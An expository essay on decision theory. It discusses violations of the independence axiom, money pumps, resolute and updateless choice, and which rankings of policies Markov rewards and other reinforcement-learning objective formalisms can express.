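In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a preference for tossing a coin to argue against Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Machina (1989) adapted the case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In his version, a mother is indifferent between giving a treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to giving it to either child outright.

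Diamond challenges Harsanyi's assumption that the group's own preferences obey independence. Harsanyi's other main assumption, the Pareto principle, does not apply here, because the toss is worse for Abigail than getting the treat for certain and better for Benjamin than getting nothing.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant gives an example in which a preference reverses. Alice and Bob are married and are about to settle permanently in one city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They will move there if the offer comes. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob does so well in the more likely case.

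The couple therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback for an 80 per cent chance of California. Together, these preferences violate independence.

Garrabrant calls rankings of this kind *geometrically rational*. The couple rank a lottery by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, which is the square root of the product when both people have equal weight. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

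| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The square root doesn't affect the order, so we can compare the products. Without California, Boston scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and Atlanta scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With an 80 per cent chance of California, the Atlanta plan gives Alice 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob 0.84, a product of about 0.37. The Boston plan gives them 0.40 and 0.88, a product of about 0.35.

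The same rule favours the mother's toss. If each child has a utility of 1 with the treat and 0 without it, giving it to either child for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Like the Nash bargaining solution, the rule multiplies expected utilities, so its score is not the expectation of any utility over outcomes.

### Allais's choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous violation of independence in 1953. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a version with four lotteries.

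| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No utility function over money fits both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1M a utility of 1 and $5M a utility of x. Preferring L1 to L2 requires 1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x must be below 1.1. Preferring L4 to L3 requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

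The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences as rational in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. On her theory, an agent starts from the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r(p) = p² and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. L1 is worth 1, and L2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. L3 is worth 0.0121 and L4 is worth 0.02, so this agent has Allais's preferences.

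The essay *On The Independence Axiom* offers a different defence. It argues that the common 89 per cent changes how much risk a person can reasonably take, because someone with a large safety net can gamble on the remaining 11 per cent. A commenter pointed out that this predicts the opposite of what people do in Allais's case, where they play safe when the 89 per cent pays a million and gamble when it pays nothing.

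We can turn the lotteries into a decision tree by letting the 89 per cent event resolve first. With probability 0.89 the chooser gets a fixed prize, which is $1M in one version of the tree and $0 in the other. With probability 0.11 she reaches a node where she can either take $1M for certain or gamble on a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise get nothing. If the fixed prize is $1M, planning to take the sure million gives her L1 and planning to gamble gives her L2. If the fixed prize is $0, the same two plans give her L3 and L4.

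Someone with Allais's preferences therefore plans to take the million in one version and to gamble in the other, but the choice at the node is the same in both. Suppose that, considering only what is still possible at the node, she prefers the sure million. Then in the version where the other branch pays nothing, she plans to gamble but takes the million when she reaches the node. She ends up with L3, although she prefers L4. If she prefers the gamble at the node, she departs from her plan in the version where she planned to take the million. The agent in the example of Buchak's theory does this, since the gamble at the node is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth only 1.

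She can lose money even if she foresees her own choices. Suppose she would take the million at the node. Before anything resolves, a dealer offers her a contract that costs $100 and binds her to gamble there. She knows that if she declines she will take the million, so declining amounts to L3. She prefers L4 less $100 to L3, so she signs. Whatever happens, she is $100 poorer than if she had declined the contract and gambled at the node anyway, as a chooser who keeps to her plans would do.

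This money pump, which Gustafsson credits to Hammond, works only if she has a strict preference at the node, and Allais's two preferences don't imply one. Gustafsson fills this gap by adapting an argument from Howard Raiffa. A fair coin decides whether she holds L2 or L3. The dealer will then offer to replace L2 with L1, or L3 with L4, for $200. She will accept either offer because she prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. But a fair toss between L1 and L4 gives the same chances as a fair toss between L2 and L3, which are 5 per cent for $5M, 50 per cent for $1M and 45 per cent for nothing. Accepting would therefore cost her $200 whichever way the coin lands and leave her overall chances unchanged. If the dealer offers at the start to cancel both later offers for $100, she will pay, although she could have kept the original toss for free by refusing every trade.

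### Hammond's proof and Machina's reply

Hammond opens his 1988 paper, in a passage that the philosopher Isaac Levi quotes, by calling it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory that acts are valued by their consequences. He derives independence for decision trees in general from this hypothesis.

The derivation requires an agent to choose at each node as she would if the tree began there. It also requires her to choose the same outcomes from any two trees that offer the same possibilities, whatever their shape. In Allais's case, the node contains the same choice in both versions, so by the first requirement she must either take the million in both, which gives her L1 and L3, or gamble in both, which gives her L2 and L4. By the second requirement, she must make the same choices when she picks between whole lotteries at the start, so she cannot prefer L1 in one pair and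 L4 in the other. The argument doesn't depend on the amounts of money, so it works for any two lotteries mixed with a common third one.

An agent can avoid this conclusion by giving up either requirement. The chooser who paid for the contract practises *sophisticated choice*, which means she predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She treats the rest of the tree as the whole tree, but her outcome depends on whether she chooses at the start or later. A chooser who keeps to her plan gets the same outcomes from trees of either shape, but her choice at the node depends on what she would have got on the other branch.

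*On The Independence Axiom* argues from this that independence is sufficient but not necessary to avoid exploitation. It originally listed sophisticated choice as a second way to avoid it. Thornley objected that a sophisticated chooser can still pay for something she could have kept for free, and the author added a note agreeing. Of these two ways to keep Allais's preferences, only keeping to the plan stops the money pumps.

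Machina argues that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it has passed, so a rational agent need not ignore the branches that did not happen. The mother tosses her coin and it lands on heads, so Abigail gets the treat. If the mother now considered her options afresh, she would be indifferent between the children and would prefer to toss again, and then again after that. Instead, she gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance.

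The person at Allais's node remembers whether the other branch would have paid a million or nothing, and her preference there can depend on that. If it does, she can carry out her plan without going against what she wants at the time.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* defends *resolute choice*. A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree, adopts the best plan and carries it out, even at nodes where she would have chosen differently without the plan. The argument for resolute choice is that she does better by her own standards, since she gets L4 for free while a sophisticated agent pays $100 for it.

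Gustafsson objects that no account of what happens at the node makes this rational. Suppose the chooser prefers the million when she gets there, but gambles because she planned to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. Defenders answer that the plan serves her ends, because it gave her L4 when she would otherwise have had L3. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason only before the 89 per cent event resolved. At the node she can no longer get L3 or L4, and must choose between the gamble and a million dollars, which she prefers.

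Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she wants to gamble when she reaches the node. She then escapes the money pump, but she gives up the preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to deviate, as the ropes did for Odysseus. But binding herself is an extra option that the original tree does not contain. If we add it, we can make it bad enough that she won't choose it. Gustafsson makes the same point about an option to change her preferences.

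McClennen also suggested that a resolute agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson answers that any such preference belongs among her overall preferences, which the axioms apply to. The outcomes should then record whether she kept to her plan. But Gustafsson sees no reason for her to care about that at the node, once her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

In a weaker version of the idea, she follows the plan unless she prefers to depart from it. Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps is similar. The weaker version doesn't help in Allais's tree, because there she strictly prefers to depart.

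Gustafsson's objections are strong if the agent's preferences at the node concern only the prizes she can still win, but weaker if her preferences were always about whole policies. Before the event resolved, such an agent ranked gambling at the node above taking the million, and she still does afterwards, so she neither acts against a preference nor changes one. *On The Independence Axiom* gives Thornley an answer of this kind, on behalf of an agent that cares about the whole path of its wealth. The drawback is that her preference at the node depends on a branch she knows did not happen. Machina finds this reasonable and Gustafsson does not. Money-pump arguments cannot settle this disagreement, because an agent with such preferences never pays.

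The essay's main example, an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, is less convincing. Suppose a fair coin repeatedly multiplies whatever the agent stakes by 1.5 or 0.6. The stake grows by 5 per cent a round on average, but a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so an agent that stakes everything each time will almost certainly lose nearly all its wealth. An agent that maximises long-run growth will therefore stake only part of its wealth each round.

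But as a commenter pointed out, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth does the same, and it satisfies independence. The essay's author replied that the two agents differ when gains add instead of multiplying, because the growth agent then becomes risk-neutral. Another commenter observed that agents that satisfy independence also keep to their plans. To support the essay's case, the example needs a node where a fresh evaluation would favour departing from the plan but the growth agent keeps to the plan anyway.

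### Updateless choice

An *updateless* agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it starts with, and does not rank policies again after making observations. Counterfactual mugging is a standard example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands on tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands on heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. An agent that ranks its options again after seeing tails will refuse, which means it would have got nothing on heads either.

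Paying the $100 on tails does not violate independence, though it can seem to, since the agent prefers keeping $100 to losing it but chooses the gamble that includes the loss. The two gambles have no common part, because heads pays $10,000 under one policy and nothing under the other. An agent that ranks policies by expected money therefore obeys independence and still pays on tails. Because the predictor responds to the policy itself, the outcome map D is not the simple product it was for the courier, but the policy's value is still the expectation of u under D(π).

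For this reason, people often describe updateless choice as maximising expected utility with policies as the options. Garrabrant replies that an updateless agent could start with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent follows the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. The ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence, so Alice and Bob could use their geometric ranking.

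Garrabrant also makes a stronger claim, in a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes that once an agent makes an observation, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently.

Suppose the job offer does not come, and a dealer will let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they considered only the two remaining cities, they would pay. An updateless couple would refuse, because they still count the 80 per cent chance Bob had of moving to California. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that was good for him overall.

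One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* doubted that updateless agents violate independence at all. On this view, the agent still has a numerical utility and obeys independence when it chooses a policy, although the utility is no longer about the same things. This is true if the agent's ranking of policies comes from an outcome utility, as in the counterfactual mugging. It is also true of any agent with a policy utility U, which the couple could have too, but in a much weaker sense, because U can rank policies in any order.

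Another participant in Garrabrant's discussion noted that if an agent chooses a policy only once, it has no other decisions for that choice to be consistent with. An observer also learns little from one choice about how the agent ranks its options. If the couple added up their expected utilities and counted Alice's twice, the Atlanta plan would score 1.72 and the Boston plan 1.68, so an observer could take them for expected-utility maximisers. With the same weights, Atlanta would also score higher if there were no chance of California, by 1.4 to 1.2. The observer would find out that the weights were wrong only by seeing the couple choose in that second case.

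Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, recalls in a comment on the essay that the theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. The original version still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, as a placeholder until someone found the right way to handle such uncertainty. Wei Dai believes the problem is still open.

Some arguments for independence do not rely on exploitation. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a 2012 essay by Benja Fallenstein that defends expected utility for an agent choosing among whole plans. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that considers every possible lookup table specifying what to do in every situation. She compares independence to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive than it seems now, and the other would make it no less attractive, the plan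 should already seem more attractive.

Fallenstein's rule favours Boston as Alice and Bob's fallback. The fallback matters only if the offer doesn't come, and then they are choosing between two cities, of which they prefer Boston when the cities are compared on their own. The couple can reply that, without the offer, Boston is the better choice only if they ignore the chance that Bob had. The rule is convincing if the value of each branch doesn't depend on the other branches, but the couple reject that assumption. Fallenstein's argument therefore gives an updateless agent a reason to obey independence only if the agent already values branches separately.

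### Writing the process into the outcomes

Gustafsson agrees that the mother is being reasonable but denies that she has to care about branches that did not happen. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. If the fair outcome has a utility of 1 for either child and the unfair one has 0.8, then the toss is worth 1 and simply picking a child is worth 0.8, so her preference for the toss satisfies independence.

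The same approach works for the courier's employer. If the histories record whether a coin decided the vehicle, she can add 0.1 to the utility of every delivery where it did. The toss is then worth 0.7, against 0.6 for each policy without it. The histories would also need to record the coin's bias, since a coin that almost always lands on heads would not be fair to the villages.

Thornley defends independence against Allais's case by arguing that two ways of winning nothing may be different outcomes, because someone who gave up a certain million may be more disappointed than someone who was always likely to win nothing. A commenter suggested testing this with lotteries whose results the chooser never learns, for example because the money goes to a charity. If people still chose in Allais's way, disappointment could not be the explanation. Thornley knew of no such study. Another commenter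 said they would still choose L1 and L4, but one person's guess about a hypothetical choice is weak evidence.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that describing outcomes in enough detail can protect the axiom from any evidence, while Allais's preferences do violate it if outcomes are only amounts of money. Defenders of the axiom therefore have to say which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about.

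Gustafsson accepts this, and argues that it is rational to care about fairness but not to care for its own sake about having kept to a plan or having avoided a money pump. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The case against resolute choice therefore depends partly on a judgement about what is worth caring about that does not follow from the axioms.

The couple's preferences are harder to write into the outcomes. Recording that no job offer came isn't enough, because they also get no offer when they simply choose between Atlanta and Boston, and then they choose Boston. The outcome has to record how likely the offer was. With the utilities in the table, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback when the chance of an offer is above 25 per cent, and Boston when it is below.

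That chance is not part of any history, just as Barbara's reaction was not part of a history in which you leave. An outcome such as "Atlanta, after an 80 per cent chance of California" also cannot be a prize in a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of California, so it causes the same problem for constructing u as a treat given without a draw. Money-pump arguments have a similar problem. Gustafsson notes that an outcome that describes the rest of the decision tree can occur only in trees that fit the description, so the trees these arguments need may be impossible. Describing outcomes in this much detail makes the couple's preferences compatible with independence, but it also removes the main argument for obeying independence.

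## Which rankings of policies a reward function can express

Alice and Bob could include anything they liked in their outcomes, even the chance of a job offer that never came. An engineer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning is usually much more restricted. She writes a *Markov reward*, a function that assigns a number to each *transition*, or step of a history. Bowling and colleagues define a transition as an observation and the action that follows it, while others define it as the agent's state, its action and the state it reaches next. Under either definition, the reward on Tuesday cannot depend on what happened on Monday unless the agent's situation on Tuesday shows it.

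In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues point out that if rewards may depend on the whole history so far, the hypothesis follows from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If the empty history has a utility of 0 and the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the history's utility, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Calculating these rewards requires remembering everything that has happened.

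A Markov reward needs no such memory, but it contains far fewer numbers than a utility over histories. A courier who sees one of two kinds of weather each day and picks one of two vehicles has four possible transitions, so her Markov reward consists of four numbers, while a utility over five-day histories consists of 4⁵ = 1,024.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove exactly when a Markov reward is enough to represent an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories. They add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to the usual four. Write t·A for the lottery that starts with transition t and continues with lottery A. The axiom requires that each transition t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

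1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

In other words, putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). The axiom uses mixtures because a preference relation has no numbers to subtract. Once the agent has a utility function, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

If γ(t) is 1, the mixtures are fair coin tosses. Suppose t is a dull Monday. In the first toss, heads gives the Monday followed by a good week, and tails gives a bad week immediately. The second toss swaps the good and bad weeks. The Monday is equally likely in both, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which week the Monday delays.

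The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ such that the empty history has utility 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

One direction follows from setting B to the empty history in the equation for differences. This gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), so r(t) is the utility of the one-step history t. For example, suppose a delivery has a reward of 1 if it is on time, 0.6 if late and 0 if lost, and the discount is always 0.5. If the first delivery is on time, the second is lost and the third is late, the history has utility 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.15.

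The agent's preferences also determine the discount. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent cares about the undiscounted sum of rewards. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a discount of 0 at some step means that later rewards don't count. The theorem, together with the assumption that a policy's rank depends only on the histories it produces, determines which rankings of policies Markov rewards can express in this framework.

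The fifth axiom generalises axioms from earlier papers. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses *memorylessness*, which requires an agent to compare two futures in the same way whatever came before. In the paper's example, an agent reaches a junction by one of two routes and then chooses between two exits. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow it to prefer one exit after the first route and the other after the second. Memorylessness rules this out and leads to the same formula for u, except that the multiplier on the future can be any positive number, including one above 1.

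Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. A discount of 0 needs an exception, because the agent is then indifferent between all futures after that step, even if it preferred one of them beforehand. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds this exception into the axiom. If γ(t) is always 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to another of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axioms, *additivity*, which gives the plain total.

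Both groups build on Silviu Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Pitis started from preferences over state-policy pairs instead of lotteries over histories. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis showed that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, which is why the later theorems also let the discount vary between transitions. One of Pitis's axioms excludes preferences about what an agent would do in states it never reaches, and another deals with endless histories.

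### The same vehicle out and back

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a designer describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each kind of description, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their main example has two states with two actions in each, and the agent visits both states whatever it does. The designer accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, the task becomes to take the same action in both. Suppose a courier travels to a client and back, by air or by road on each leg. Her employer wants her to use the same vehicle both ways, so that she doesn't leave an aircraft or a lorry behind.

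Let a and b be the rewards for going out by air and by road, c and d the rewards for returning by air and by road, and γ the discount on the return leg.

| Way out | Way back | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| air | air | yes | a + γc |
| road | road | yes | b + γd |
| air | road | no | a + γd |
| road | air | no | b + γc |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the other two. If both acceptable policies ranked above both of the others, the first sum would be larger. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four rewards or the discount can produce the employer's ranking.

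A utility over histories can produce this ranking by giving 1 to each history in which the vehicles match and 0 to the rest, because each history contains both choices. In the earlier same-vehicle ranking, where the courier chose by the weather, each delivery showed only one of her choices, so even a utility over histories could not produce it.

The employer's preferences violate temporal γ-indifference. She prefers the courier to return by air after flying out and by road after driving out. The axiom requires the utility difference between returning by air and returning by road, after either outbound trip, to be a nonnegative multiple of the same difference with no outbound trip. It therefore can't be positive after one outbound trip and negative after the other, as her preferences require.

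The employer can solve the problem by including the outward vehicle in the state on the way back. A Markov reward can then give 1 for a return trip in the matching vehicle. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others described a construction of this kind in 2022. But each added fact multiplies the number of states, and if the state includes the agent's whole history, the agent never visits the same state twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

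The equal sums also affect less demanding tasks. If the employer objects only to driving both ways, no reward can make the other three policies exactly equal and still rank them above driving both ways. But she can give 1 for each leg by air and 0 for each leg by road. Without discounting, flying both ways is then worth 2, each mixed policy 1 and driving both ways 0. This ranks all three acceptable policies above driving both ways, but it also ranks flying both ways above the mixed policies.

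Abel and colleagues also give a general condition. If a Markov reward ranks a set of deterministic policies above all others, then changing the action in one state at a time must be enough to turn any policy in the set into any other without leaving the set. This is because such changes can make any policy optimal without ever lowering its value, so a policy that starts in the set stays in it. The courier's task fails this condition because its two acceptable policies differ on both legs, and changing only one leg gives an unacceptable policy. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

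For each policy, one can compute the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so every requirement on the ranking is a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming to find a reward function that meets the requirements or show that none exists. They tested this on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

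They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward is suitable in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a reward for the task, even though it is expressible in each one.

### Several rewards, risk and possibility

Making a single policy optimal is much easier than expressing a whole ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. As in Shah's recipe, the reward can be given only for the policy's own actions. Skalse and Abate focus on whole rankings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

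A designer may start with several rewards, such as one for a taxi's safety and another for its punctuality. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on their expected returns under these rewards, then a weighted sum of the rewards also reproduces it. They compare this to Harsanyi's theorem, but their proof has to cover infinite histories and can use only the lotteries that policies produce.

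The result excludes ranking policies by their worst expected return across several rewards. Suppose one policy scores (1, 0) on two rewards and another scores (0, 1). Each has a minimum of 0, but a coin toss between them scores (0.5, 0.5) and has a minimum of 0.5. This ranking violates independence, so a utility over histories could not express it either, and adding more information to the state would not help.

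Another option is to keep the rewards separate and accept every policy that reaches a minimum on each. For example, one reward could give the courier 1 for flying out and −1 for flying back, and a second could give the opposite amounts. Without discounting, of the four deterministic policies, only the two that use the same vehicle both ways score at least 0 on both rewards. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some list of rewards characterises it in this way. But a courier who tosses a coin on each leg also averages 0 on both rewards, even though she comes back in a different vehicle half the time.

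Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return has a utility over histories and satisfies the four original axioms. But Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount is constant and at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another reward's return on every possible sequence of states and actions. More generally, if two Markov rewards rank all such sequences in the same order, the return of one is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant.

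The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. If the environment branches like a tree, so that each state can be reached by only one path, a designer can assign any utility to the end of each branch. But she would need to know the environment in detail, and the same reward could lead to different behaviour in another environment.

Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty for variance. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. If the objective is the mean minus more than twice the variance, the second policy is better. The right choice then depends on the earlier reward, which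 a policy based only on the current state cannot use.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. A Markov reward can then make the second policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the whole ranking. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1, yet prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. This violates independence, because moving half the probability from 1 to the preferred total of 2 makes the lottery worse. Researchers are still working on objectives of this general kind. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), for example, is about risk-sensitive learning with general discounting.

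Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent can follow this instruction without ever returning. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But the list changes when the available routes change, so unless the instruction reduces to an ordinary reward, no single Markov reward expresses it in every environment. This is a serious limitation for an engineer who trains an agent in simulation and then deploys it somewhere slightly different.

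### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to state an objective, which they call formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, and they keep the discount constant. The table groups together formalisms that they prove equally expressive.

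| Formalism | What determines a policy's rank |
|---|---|
| Markov rewards | expected discounted sum of rewards |
| Limit average reward | average reward per step in the long run |
| Linear temporal logic | probability that the history satisfies a formula, such as "eventually reach the goal" |
| Reward machines | expected discounted sum of rewards that can depend on a finite memory |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | expected discounted sum of rewards, minus a charge that depends on the policy's action probabilities |
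| Inner nonlinear Markov rewards; inner multi-objective learning; functions from histories to numbers | expectation of any function of the history |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | any function of the expected return |
| Outer multi-objective learning; functions of expected transition counts; functions of lotteries over histories | any number attached to the policy's lottery |
| Generalised outer multi-objective learning; orderings of expected transition counts; orderings of lotteries over histories | any ranking of the lotteries |
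| Functions from policies to numbers | any number attached to the policy |
| Policy orderings | any ranking of the policies |

Some of these formalisms contain others. A reward machine that doesn't use its memory is a Markov reward, and one with a single bit of memory could express the employer's wish for the same vehicle on the way out and the way back. A function of the history can express anything that Markov rewards, reward machines or linear temporal logic can. A formalism that allows any ranking of policies contains all the others.

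But ways of specifying an objective can't all be put in a single order from least to most expressive. Limit average reward, linear temporal logic, reward machines, regularised learning and outer nonlinear rewards can each express some ranking that the other four cannot. Limit average reward ignores any difference that lasts only for a finite time at the start. Linear temporal logic can't rank three deterministic policies as best, middling and worst in a deterministic environment, because each policy either satisfies the formula or fails it.

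Under a formula such as "eventually reach the goal", a tiny change in a policy can make its value jump. Suppose an agent moves to its goal with probability p at each step and otherwise waits. If p is 0, it never arrives, but if p is even slightly above 0, it is certain to arrive eventually, so the probability of satisfying the formula jumps from 0 to 1. Under a discounted Markov reward, a tiny change in the policy can change its value only slightly, because a very late arrival counts for almost nothing.

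Some of the equivalences depend on giving the designer unrealistic freedom. For instance, a single return can stand in for a whole history if the designer picks rewards so that no two histories have the same return. A second function can then map each return to its history's utility, but that function may be so irregular that no learning algorithm could use it. Outer multi-objective learning may also need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards with ten states and four actions.

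Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general, but they did not study how expressiveness affects the difficulty of optimisation. Their suspicion is plausible. Under a Markov reward, an agent that tries one policy learns something about every other policy that makes some of the same transitions. If a designer can rank the policies in any order, one policy's rank is no evidence about another's. The agent might then have to try them all, and with just ten states and four actions there are over a million deterministic policies.

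Many useful objectives are less extreme. Skalse and Abate point out that if an objective is a smooth function of several expected returns, an algorithm can calculate how it changes with the policy and adjust the policy accordingly. Work on *convex* reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with general utilities, uses functions of the expected transition counts and restricts the shape of those functions. One such objective is for a robot to spread its time evenly over the rooms of a house. If the house has only a kitchen and a hall, a robot that tosses a coin to decide where to spend the whole day achieves this objective perfectly, because its expected time in each room is equal, even though it visits only one room on any given day.

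### Paying for randomness

In regularised reinforcement learning, an agent's score depends on its action probabilities as well as its rewards. The most familiar case is an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An agent's entropy is the sum of −p ln p over its actions, where p is the probability of each action. This is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action and about 0.69 if it chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin.

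Suppose an agent makes one choice between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0, and its policy's score is the expected reward plus a bonus for entropy. If the bonus equals the entropy, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.73. It scores 0.73 for the expected reward plus 0.58 for the entropy, or 1.31, while a policy that always takes the better action scores only 1. If the bonus is a tenth of the entropy, the best policy takes the worse action with probability less than 1 in 10,000.

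No utility over histories can express this ranking, because it could never put a random policy above every deterministic one, as with the courier's coin tosses. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make a uniformly random policy the only optimal one. Adding an entropy bonus makes a fair coin toss between two actions strictly best when both have the same reward.

The bonus also depends on when the agent randomises. An agent that tosses a coin at each step receives the bonus, but one that tosses a coin only once, at the start, to choose between two deterministic policies does not, because neither policy is random.

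### Rankings that numbers cannot represent

Some rankings can't be represented even by giving every policy its own number. Suppose a firm ranks couriers by their chance of an accident, and considers speed only if two couriers have exactly the same chance. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

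Suppose there is a slow policy and a fast policy for every accident probability between 0 and 1. Safer policies rank above riskier ones, and fast ranks above slow when the probabilities are equal. A policy utility U would have to give the fast policy at each probability a higher number than the slow one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different probabilities could not overlap, because both of the safer policies rank above both of the riskier ones. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational numbers, so no such U exists. This problem does not arise with a finite number of policies, because they can be numbered in order.

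Subramani and colleagues use rankings of this kind to show that orderings of lotteries can express something that functions from policies to numbers cannot. Functions from policies to numbers can also distinguish two policies that differ only in what they do in a state neither ever reaches, which orderings of lotteries cannot do.

Lexicographic rankings of lotteries violate the continuity axiom. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but this utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend this result to sequences of events. If the preferences are also memoryless, the formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) still holds, but the rewards and utilities are lists and the discount γ(t) is a matrix. This matrix allows later utilities of high priority to affect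 the value of lower priorities, but never the reverse.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom called *Safety First*, under which one outcome is unsafe and any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If preferences between safe lotteries also satisfy continuity, two numbers are enough. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and then the expected reward.

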